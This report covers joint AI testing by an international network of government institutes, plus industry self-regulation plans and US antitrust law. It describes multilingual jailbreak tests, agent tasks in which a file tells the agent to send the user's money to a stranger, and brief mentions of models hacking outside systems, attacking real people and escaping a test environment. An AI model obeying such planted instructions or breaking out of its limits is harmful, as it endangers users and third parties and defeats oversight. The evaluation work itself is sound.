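Nine countries and the European Union test AI models together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members mainly contribute staff time and knowledge, whereas the Alignment Project pools its backers' money. The network published the results of three joint tests between November 2024 and July 2025. Members wanted to improve testing methods more than to rank models. Anyone can download most of the models they tested. No company had to show them an unreleased model, and they could publish their findings.

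### Members, leaders and a change of name

The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are government bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. According to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, the United States was the network's first chair. At the launch, governments and philanthropies promised more than $11 million for research on the dangers of AI-generated content, such as fake sexual images and impersonation.

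The network's first chair, Elizabeth Kelly of the United States, resigned after President Trump took office, and the post stayed vacant until members elected Oliver Ilott, then director of UK AISI, in July 2025. Goo (2025) reports in *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK's AISI, Elected as Next Chair of International* that the members also argued about the word "safety" in the network's original name, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The United States wanted to replace it with "standards" and Britain with "security", to match the names of their own institutes, while Japan, Singapore and South Korea wanted to keep it.

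In December 2025, members meeting in San Diego adopted the present name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. Britain became the network's coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes a renewed focus on the science of measurement. The American institute also has a more political aim. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), it hopes its participation will "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". China therefore seems unlikely to join soon.

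| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Maths, reading and general knowledge | Safeguards in ten languages | AI agents |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Four unnamed models |
| Members taking part | US, UK and Singapore, with advice from others | All except the US | All except the US |

### How a maths score rose by six points

For the November 2024 joint test, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same three public benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They knew that two were probably too easy for leading models, but mainly wanted to see whether their scores would match. The scores differed on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where Singapore reported 89.9% and the United States 96.4%.

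All three institutes had shown the model eight solved problems and asked it to reason step by step. When they exchanged code and logs, they found that they had set different limits on answer length and used different software to extract the final answer from the model's text. A short limit can cut a model off before it finishes, and the software can pick the wrong number. For example, if a model correctly wrote "She has 18 eggs left, which is 1.5 dozen", a program that looked for the last number would record 1.5. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that Singapore's score rose to 96.2% after the institutes fixed these problems.

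The original gap of 6.5 percentage points was very unlikely to be due to chance. GSM8K's usual test set has 1,319 problems, so the standard error of the difference between the two scores was about one point. Someone comparing these scores might have concluded that they came from different models. Britain's score of 94.8% was still 1.6 points below the American one, about twice the standard error, so some smaller difference in method may have remained. One difference was that Britain had not used the same eight examples as the other two.

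The institutes also got different results on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes questions the text does not answer. The model scored 82.7 in the American test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in Britain's, on a scale that rewards both correctness and completeness. This time the difference came from a deliberate choice by the American team, which had asked the model to reason first and had spent longer improving its instructions, while the other two had used basic ones. The American score is probably a better guide to what the model can do, and the other two to what someone gets from a simple prompt.

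### Safeguards in ten languages

In February 2025, the network's members tested whether models that refuse harmful requests in English also refuse them in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes their tests of Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.

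The full test had 699 prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. They came from public collections by MLCommons (an industry consortium), Meta and Japan's National Institute of Informatics. Singapore's institute ran the tests in all ten languages on Moonshot, an open-source toolkit that does much the same job as Inspect. The other members helped translate more than 6,000 prompts, mostly by having native speakers check or correct machine translations. They then read the answers in the languages they knew. Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests on different computing set-ups.

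Some members brought in outside researchers. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists researchers from the University of New South Wales, the national science agency's Data61, the Gradient Institute, Harmony Intelligence and Mileva Security Labs. Mistral, Google and Meta contributed mainly through models and data they had already published, which the institutes could use without asking.

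Human readers judged 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's to be acceptable, meaning safe and relevant. The published results do not show which model received which score. Both models generally did slightly worse in languages other than English. Jailbreaks were the weakest area, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably. Surprisingly, both models protected privacy less well in English than in several other languages.

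A third AI model also graded the answers. Its grades differed from those of human graders on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones, but on no more than 5% in four of the ten languages. When they differed, it was usually because the tested model had given a warning followed by harmful help, and the grading model had passed the answer because of the warning. In one case, a user with a lock of a named man's hair asked about testing its DNA. The tested model explained what the test would need and suggested consulting a lawyer. The grading model passed this answer, but the human grader thought it encouraged the user.

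Translation could also change what a prompt tested. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Canada's institute, which handled Cantonese, judged the answers by Canadian law, under which the copyright had expired at the start of 2016, so the request was harmless and a model would have been wrong to refuse it.

Vij and colleagues warn that most results come from one run per language and that few people checked each other's grading. The exercise still supports the case for large groups in multilingual testing, because a single company or institute would have struggled to find people who could judge answers in all ten languages.

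### Agents that leak data or commit fraud

The July 2025 test moved from chatbots to agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) divides the test into two parts. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led the work on hacking.

For the first part, two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Hindi was new, and Cantonese and Malay dropped out. The agents' tools, such as email, were simulated, so an agent could try to send money without moving any. The tasks put agents in three kinds of situation:

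| Situation | Example | Safe response |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for something harmful | Find a fake passport | Refuse |
| The task is harmless, but a file or web page contains a hostile instruction | Read a file that tells the agent to send the user's money to a stranger | Do the task and ignore the instruction |
| The task is harmless but carries a hidden risk | Post a list of tweets, one of which contains a password | Leave out the password or ask the user |

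Most tasks came from public collections, some of them built by companies and universities. Kenya wrote ten more about fraud. Tasks needed adapting as well as translating, so the Hindi version replaced Kenya's M-Pesa payment service with Airtel Money. Translating the tools was harder. If a translator changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool, the tool could fail, and the agent would seem less capable than it was.

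Singapore ran the agents, and people from the participating institutes graded the agents' behavior. Model A, the larger model, passed about 46% of tasks on average across the languages, and Model B passed about 23%. Seah and colleagues note that the best results were worse than those in the worst category of the earlier chatbot test, though the two tests used different models and tasks.

These pass rates measure more than safety, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not complete it. When tested in English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks.

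An agent could also look safe because it lacked skill. Model B did 8 percentage points better at protecting sensitive information in Farsi than in English. The Canadian researchers who studied the Farsi results suspected that the model was worse at following hostile instructions in Farsi. Both agents often began a harmful task in Farsi and then failed to finish it. The researchers expect models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves, unless their safeguards improve too.

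Small differences between languages mean little with so few tasks. Model A passed 57.1% in English and 47.4% in Farsi. If the two sets of results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.571 × 0.429 / 156 + 0.474 × 0.526 / 156) ≈ 0.056

The 9.7-point gap is less than twice its standard error, so it could be due to chance. The gap between the two models in English is nearly 33 points, about six times its standard error, so it is much less likely to be due to chance.

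Two other models also graded the agents, and they did worse than the judge in the chatbot test. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that their grades differed from human grades on about 23% and 28% of tasks on average. In most languages they were too lenient. For example, when an agent started a harmful task and then paused to ask the user a question, people counted this as a failure because the agent had already begun to help, but a judge sometimes passed it because the agent had not finished. A judge that differed from people on 23% of tasks and was always more lenient would raise the pass rate by 23 points, as much as the average gap between Models A and B. Real errors partly cancel out, but they are too common to rely on such a judge alone.

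### Hacking tests and the effect of settings

For the hacking part, UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models, Model E and Model F, on two public sets of challenges. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results. The United States did not take part in the July 2025 test, but the testers used code published by the US institute for one of the sets, Cybench, which has 40 professional-level challenges. American representatives also attended the Vancouver meeting where the network presented the results, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

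Success rates depended most on the choice of challenges. In one set of runs, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts at the 79 easier challenges, known as Intercode, but only about 10% of attempts at Cybench. The figures for Model F were 56.5% and 8%. Doubling the limit on how much text an agent could read and write, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, made almost no difference. Model E often reached the limit by repeating unproductive steps, while Model F tended to end its attempts early.

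Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are, had more effect. If a token has probability p at a temperature of 1, its probability at temperature T is proportional to

p^(1/T)

A model choosing between two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10% would pick the less likely one about 1.8% of the time at a temperature of 0.55 and about 12.9% of the time at 1.15. An agent makes thousands of such choices in a long task. Raising the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 lowered Model E's average score on Intercode by about 39%, but had little effect on Model F.

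Model E's greater sensitivity to its settings may reflect the test set-up more than the models. The testers had limited Model F, but not Model E, to the 64 most likely tokens at each step, which removes the strangest choices. The published summary also seems to name the wrong model. The detailed results repeatedly show that Model E was more sensitive, but the list of key findings names Model F, and UK AISI repeats this on its website, so a reader who used only the summary could adjust the wrong model's settings.

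Faulty tasks lowered the scores too. One challenge told agents to use the file "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", and this mistake ruined four out of ten attempts. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. Some of those attempts might have failed anyway, but Model F was probably better at hacking than its score suggested.

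Seah and colleagues therefore recommend checking that agents can complete every task. UK AISI led this part of the work but did not follow the agreed practice a year later. In the test where Mythos 5 attacked outsiders, some of UK AISI's instructions ruled out the intended solution.

### From principles to written guidance

The joint tests gave the members practical experience to draw on when they met in San Diego in December 2025. In February 2026 they published the principles they had agreed there, which appear in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Under these principles, evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, and explain their methods well enough for others to repeat it. They should choose settings that suit the purpose, check the results for faults and report how uncertain they are. Each test should have its own description,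 with main findings that a non-specialist can understand. Evaluators should also consider how a model performs in other languages and cultures.

The agreement is bland, as critics of large groups might expect, and few people would object to it. The network (NAAIMES) followed it with more specific guidance in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) is for outside evaluators who use existing tests that software can score. It advises them to keep full logs, try a small run first, and compare an automatic judge's grades with those of people.

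It also distinguishes scoring answers from obtaining them. Scoring should always be the same for every model, because otherwise the judges might differ more than the models do. Prompts and settings may vary if the aim is to find the best each model can do. By this rule, the institutes were right to fix the scoring of the maths test, but the different reading scores were acceptable as long as readers knew how each team had prompted the model.

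NAAIMES considers it one of the most serious common mistakes to adjust a test on the same questions used to report its result. It recommends that evaluators set aside a few questions for a first look, use 70% to 80% to improve their prompts and settings, and keep the other 20% to 30% for the final score. This advice would have been useful to Anthropic and NNSA, which repeatedly adjusted their nuclear classifier after seeing its errors.

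Following this advice makes the final result less precise, which matters most when a test is small. With 200 questions, an evaluator might keep 50 for the end. If the model got 80% of those right, the standard error would be about 5.7 percentage points, twice what it would be with all 200. According to the guidance, its percentages are a rule of thumb, and the number of questions in each group matters more.

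The guidance does not cover agents, tests of safeguards or how to interpret results. The last two joint tests covered safeguards and agents, so the members have yet to turn much of what they learned into shared instructions. Evaluators can still apply some of the advice to agents. For instance, NAAIMES suggests switching off internet access where it is not essential, mainly to stop models looking up the answers. In the same month, UK AISI, the network's coordinator, gave agents open internet access in the test that led to attacks on real people.

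Members also left several questions open in San Diego. They did not agree on whether every test needs a theory of how the ability it measures could cause harm, or on how much freedom evaluators should have in laying out their reports. In July 2026 individual members offered their own answers to other questions. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises them:

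- Canada's institute favours as much openness as possible, except for details that could help someone build weapons, carry out cyber-attacks or get round safeguards.
- France's institute suggests that evaluators with little money first ask what decision a test will inform, then start with quick tests and go further only if those find something.
- Singapore's institute wants tests of whole AI products, under conditions close to real use, as well as of the models inside them.

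The network plans to write guidance on agents next. UK AISI does not announce a fourth joint test.

### Declarations in autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, governments made several new promises to cooperate. Most were still plans, whereas the joint tests had already produced data and methods that others could examine. On 13 October, Britain and Canada renewed the partnership between their institutes, first announced in May 2024. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) promises regular exchanges about the abilities and risks of frontier models, and work on common security standards. The two countries agreed only to "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated tests.

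Canada and the United Kingdom both belong to the network, but a smaller partnership can handle more sensitive material. The two countries plan to share some of it through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes Australia, New Zealand and the United States. Six of the network's ten members are outside that alliance, so the whole network could not easily use this material in a joint test.

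Other agreements focused more on controlling AI than on studying it. On 21 September, supporters presented the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the UN General Assembly. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, signed it, according to the Cabinet Office. In November, Canada joined Bahrain, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Ten companies also signed the Paris Call, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Canada's Cohere.

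The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warning of problems and shut down systems that go badly wrong. Scott (2026) reports in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce these promises.

Only two of the network's members, Canada and France, were among the six governments that signed. Even so, the promise of independent testing could help the network get access to unreleased frontier models, which its joint tests have lacked. The companies would have to agree to let several governments examine the same model, and so far they have usually preferred to deal with one or two institutes at a time.

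## Industry-wide bodies: the Frontier Model Forum and the planned standards authority

The international network brings together government institutes, which have tested models mostly without the developers' help. The Frontier Model Forum is a group of developers in which governments have little part. Three of its founders, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, now plan a second body with a larger role, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The companies have to be careful about what they agree on, because US law forbids some agreements between competitors regardless of their purpose.

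### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum in July 2023, soon after the White House had secured voluntary safety commitments from AI companies. Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* lists its aims as advancing safety research, working out best practices for frontier models, and sharing information with lawmakers, industry, academics and civil society. Amazon and Meta had joined by late 2025, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), a legal study of what rival AI companies may do together.

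The Forum publishes technical reports and short briefs on subjects such as testing for dangerous abilities, as well as its work on nuclear risk. In March 2025 the members agreed to share safety information with each other. Six companies would need 15 agreements to do this in pairs, so a single one saves a lot of negotiation. But Felstead found very few public details of how the agreement works. Outsiders cannot tell how often members use it, or whether a warning from one company has ever led another to change a model.

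The agreement also excludes developers outside the Forum, such as xAI. If a member found a jailbreak that worked on every large model and told only the other five members, xAI's users would remain exposed. Members have a sensible reason not to publish a working attack, but sharing it only within the Forum limits the benefit to the group.

The Forum's AI Safety Fund pays for independent research. Its pledges of just over $10 million would pay for about 17 projects at about $600,000 each, the average award in the Alignment Project's first round. OpenAI gave the Alignment Project three quarters as much as the Forum's founders and their philanthropic partners together had pledged to the fund. So far the fund fits the critics' prediction that members would contribute little.

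Felstead thinks an intermediary like the Forum can help with broad principles, joint policy statements and some exchange of information. He expects companies to cooperate more closely when they deal with each other directly, because they can then make binding commitments and share technical staff and resources. OpenAI and Anthropic both belonged to the Forum when they tested each other's models in 2025, but they arranged the tests between themselves.

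### From Hassabis's proposal to an industry plan

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body for frontier AI, which would test the most powerful systems before their public release. He wanted to model it on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves, rather than create a new federal agency, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as writing that the body's funding would need to be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry", because it would have to attract excellent engineers and pay for computing power.

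The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were discussing such a body by early September, before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called on AI companies on 12 September to coordinate on testing and auditing. Three days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the three companies had been working together for several weeks.

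The companies had first wanted the government to take part. The White House considered a regulator run jointly with industry and drafted an executive order, but the order stalled. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributes this to a lack of support inside the Trump administration. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, instead blames public opposition from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Nvidia's, Jensen Huang. Both explanations may be right, since the two executives could have influenced officials.

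李 reports that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government became more involved. So the government was partly responsible for the plan's lack of government oversight.

On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies were going ahead on their own and hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. By early December there was no clear public sign that they had launched it.

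### What the authority would do

The reported plan gives the authority five main tasks:

- It would support outside testing of models before release.
- Developers would follow its rules on how to report safety and security incidents.
- It would turn promises that companies have already made voluntarily into specific standards.
- It would set the qualifications that independent auditors need.
- Its benchmarks would determine which models are powerful enough to need evaluation.

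Some of these tasks address problems that two-party arrangements have not solved. For example, a common standard could guarantee evaluators more time with each model than the few days they had with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Qualifying auditors may be harder, because Ajeya Cotra's objection to talk of "auditing" applies here too. The authority could check that auditors are independent and keep secrets, but it would struggle to certify their skill at a task that nobody yet knows how to do well.

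The companies had not decided whether the authority would run tests itself, although this was central to Hassabis's proposal. US CAISI already tests models for several developers. According to 李, some people in the working group doubted that CAISI had the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted to supplement its work. Its small budget makes that a reasonable worry. But two bodies testing the same model could repeat each other's work, and the group had not agreed on how to divide it.

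Membership was also undecided. The working group did not expect the first round of evaluations to include Meta or many developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. These developers could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough.

The choice of leaders could affect how independent the authority is. 金融界 reports that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June 2026, about becoming chief executive. Possible scientific advisers included Elizabeth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises US CAISI. Both know the subject well, but METR might want the authority's approval as an auditor, and Christiano has ties to OpenAI, which the authority would oversee. Some people on the list of candidates had not yet heard from the companies, so the list is weak evidence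 of who will run the authority.

### Why enforcement matters

The reports do not explain what would happen to a company that broke the authority's rules. Incident reporting shows why this matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that six companies each have one serious incident a year. Reporting it costs a company 3 in embarrassment and lost business, and each of the other five gains 1 from the warning. If all six report, each gains

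5 × 1 − 3 = 2

A company that hides its incident still gets the other five reports, so it gains 5. Every company is better off if all of them report than if none do, but each would prefer to be the only one that doesn't.

A fine could change this. If the authority discovers a hidden incident with probability p and charges a fine F, hiding saves the company 3 but costs it pF on average. Reporting is the better choice only if

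F > 3/p

The fine has to exceed 15 if the chance of discovery is 20%, and 60 if it is 5%. A fine of 60 is twelve times what a company gains in a year from the other five reports. The chance of discovery may well be low, because even developers can miss their own incidents. Anthropic overlooked one until its staff gathered transcripts for METR. An authority without inspectors or fines would therefore depend mainly on its members' goodwill, as the Forum's information-sharing agreement does.

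### How FINRA differs

FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms, whose fees fund it. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees it. With few exceptions, the law requires firms that trade securities for the public to belong to FINRA. The SEC must approve most changes to FINRA's rules, and a firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

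| | FINRA | Planned AI authority, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to join | Nearly all brokerage firms that deal with the public | Undecided, with no law requiring membership |
| Who checks its rules | The SEC | No government body |
| What it can do to a member | Fine, suspend or expel it | Undecided |
| Who pays | Mostly the firms it regulates | Mostly industry, in Hassabis's proposal |

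The planned authority would copy FINRA's private management and industry funding, but not the government powers that make FINRA effective. A broker that FINRA expels generally cannot keep dealing with the public, but an AI company that left the authority could keep selling its models. Some customers or insurers might hesitate to deal with it.

Brokers' customers and smaller firms can also complain to the SEC if FINRA's rules favour its largest members. Under the September plan, a developer that thought the authority's standards unfair would have to persuade the companies that wrote them to change them, or go to court.

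### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, five days after news of the authority's plans, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's new term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

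1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Companies should also make sure that models do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

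The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Their promises are voluntary and create no new regulatory requirements, though according to the text it may eventually make sense to turn them into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

The accord could make the planned authority more useful. If six companies each need an outside auditor, a common standard for auditors would help outsiders compare the audit reports and make it harder for a company to hire a lenient auditor. But the accord is only one page long, excluding signatures, so much depends on how each company interprets words such as "independent".

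The fourth layer deals with a weakness of internal testing, that managers can ignore its results. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A board committee that heard such warnings directly might have acted sooner, but it could also have shared the executives' wish to move fast. Outsiders would still not learn of a warning unless the company published it.

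David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, wrote that the companies signing the accord were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". Zuckerberg and Huang both signed, though they had reportedly opposed a regulator that included the government. The accord is broad but weak because its promise is general enough for companies with very different views of regulation to accept.

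The three industry efforts overlap but do not have the same members:

| Company | In the Forum (late 2025) | Planning the authority | Signed the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia, xAI | No | No | Yes |

Only three companies take part in all three. If the authority's rules delayed their models' release, they would lose customers to the other five first. That gives them a reason to keep the rules mild or get more companies to join.

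### The case for and against self-regulation

Supporters argue that companies already have the engineers, computing power and knowledge of unreleased models that a regulator would need years to acquire. Lehane pointed to the airline industry, where competitors have long helped each other with safety. The comparison has limits because airlines also work under government regulators and investigators.

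Timing is another argument for an industry body. In September, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) described Congress as unlikely to pass any AI law before the end of the year. Lehane said that OpenAI would also support catastrophic-risk laws proposed by either of two bipartisan groups, so the company was not openly offering self-regulation as a substitute for legislation. If the authority seemed to be working, though, legislators might feel less need to act.

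Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, Stan reports. Nick Clegg also criticised the idea of AI companies policing themselves, although he used to represent one of them as a Meta executive.

Someone who had worked on the Forum told reporters that new organisations do not necessarily solve problems of AI governance, and that companies and policymakers sometimes create them in response to public concern. This criticism is hard to dismiss because the Forum's fund is small and its information sharing is largely invisible.

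Smaller developers worry instead that such an authority would have too much influence. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them and whose interests they would protect. Cohere competes with these companies, so he has a commercial interest in the dispute. Two months later, though, Cohere signed the Paris Call, which includes a promise of independent testing.

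The cost of complying with a standard could shut out small companies, even if the standard was meant only to reduce risk. Suppose that testing and audits cost any developer $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year, but 20% for one that takes in $100 million, and it could put the smaller company out of business. Applying the full requirements only to the most capable models, which are expensive to build anyway, could reduce this effect.

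Once developers of open-weight models publish the weights, they cannot recall them, monitor what users do with them or install a filter on someone else's computer. Rules that assume such controls would favour companies that keep their models on their own servers. But exempting open-weight models would leave a gap, because users can remove the models' safeguards. Leaving these developers out of the first evaluations spares them the cost for now, but they may later have to follow standards that others wrote without them.

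### What US antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust (competition) law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. A court first asks whether the companies made an agreement. If each company decides on its own to slow down, they have not broken Section 1, even if they all slow down at the same time. So Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis could each support Amodei's September call for slower development without any agreement between them.

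If there was an agreement, the court chooses how to judge it. Some agreements, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, are usually illegal "per se", meaning that the court does not consider whether they did any good. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harm.

The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general, customers and competitors can all bring antitrust cases. Private parties bring most of them and can win three times their losses. Companies would therefore still face some risk even if the current administration promised not to sue them.

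A good purpose does not automatically protect an agreement from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap work could endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument. AI companies that agreed not to undercut each other's prices so that they could all afford more safety research would probably lose for the same reason.

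Felstead does not rank every form of safety cooperation, but his analysis suggests roughly this order:

| Form of cooperation | Likely legal risk | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Testing each other's released models | Low | Each company learns little that a customer could not |
| Sharing incident reports | Low if they cover only safety | Reports might also reveal prices, customers or product plans |
| Pooling computers for safety tests | Low to moderate | Joint control of a key asset could weaken competition if it spread to products |
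| Testing each other's unreleased models | Moderate | Companies may see a rival's product and research before launch |
| Agreeing to pause development | High | A court may treat the pause as a limit on output |

The risk of sharing an incident report depends more on what it contains than on what it is called. A report that describes how a model escaped a test environment is much safer to share than one that also gives the model's release date. Companies can reduce the risk by sending reports to a neutral organisation that removes commercial details, which is one advantage of working through a body such as the Forum.

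*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) gives fear of antitrust law as a possible reason why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in 2025. They may simply have wanted to protect their secrets. Lehane said OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety. That is plausible for testing standards and incident reports, but much less so for pauses.

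### Four ways to pause

In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme for pausing AI development. Under the scheme, developers test their models for dangerous abilities, and a company whose model fails stops developing it. Other companies are told of the failure and pause work on similar models. They all resume once they have met agreed safety conditions. Felstead compares four versions of the scheme, in which the legal risk depends on why the other companies pause.

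In the first version, the companies stop voluntarily, perhaps under public pressure, which carries little legal risk because they have made no agreement. In the second, they sign a contract that obliges them all to pause if one model fails. A court could well treat this contract as an illegal limit on output, without considering whether the pause made anyone safer.

In the third version, each company signs a separate contract with the same outside auditor and promises to pause when the auditor reports that it or a competitor has failed a test. The companies have no contract with each other, but the effect is much the same as if they did, since one company's failed test stops another's work. They would have a better defence than in the second version if the auditor were independent and followed objective tests that left no room for favouritism.

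AI companies that agree to a pause might compare themselves to a sports league, but the comparison is imperfect. The Supreme Court has applied the rule of reason to some league restrictions that would normally be illegal per se, because teams have to agree on rules before they can play each other. AI companies, by contrast, can and do sell models without an agreed pause.

In the fourth version, a law requires the pause, and companies that obey it do not violate antitrust law. Government involvement can greatly reduce the antitrust risk even without a direct order. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court allowed stockbrokers to charge fixed commissions, normally a clear case of price fixing, because the SEC supervised those rates. The planned AI authority would have no such supervisor. If it tested models and its members promised to stop work whenever it reported a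 failure, the arrangement would resemble the third version. The September reports do not mention a power to order pauses, and the legal risk may be one reason.

OpenAI's charter could raise this problem because it commits the company to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it could hardly assist a rival without the rival's agreement. Felstead notes that the charter is too vague to show when the commitment would apply, so the legal question may never arise.

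### Proposed remedies

Congress could extend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which already covers many joint research projects. Under this law, courts apply the rule of reason to qualifying projects, and successful plaintiffs can recover only actual damages instead of triple damages. The law excludes agreements to limit output, but Felstead suggests allowing them when they respond to a specific danger, last for a limited time and are open to review.

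The same law protects organisations that develop technical standards if their procedures are open, balance the interests involved and include a way to appeal. An AI authority that met these conditions would also address part of Gomez's criticism, because smaller developers could help write the rules. However, the protection does not extend to the companies that take part in the organisation.

Another model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrow exemption of this kind for AI companies. It would cover information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. In September, someone familiar with the bill told Bloomberg that legislators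 had added it to the annual defence bill. As described, the exemption would help companies share incident reports but not coordinate pauses.

The Justice Department and the FTC could act without Congress. Until December 2024 they had joint guidelines on cooperation between competitors, including "safety zones" for projects unlikely to harm competition. They withdrew the guidelines as outdated, over the objection of Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC. Felstead thinks the agencies might be willing to write new guidelines that cover AI safety.

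Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could also ask the Justice Department to review their plan for the authority before they launch it. They would have to describe the plan in detail, and the department would then state whether it intended to challenge the plan. A favourable answer would reduce the risk of a government case, but a competitor that the authority excluded could still sue.
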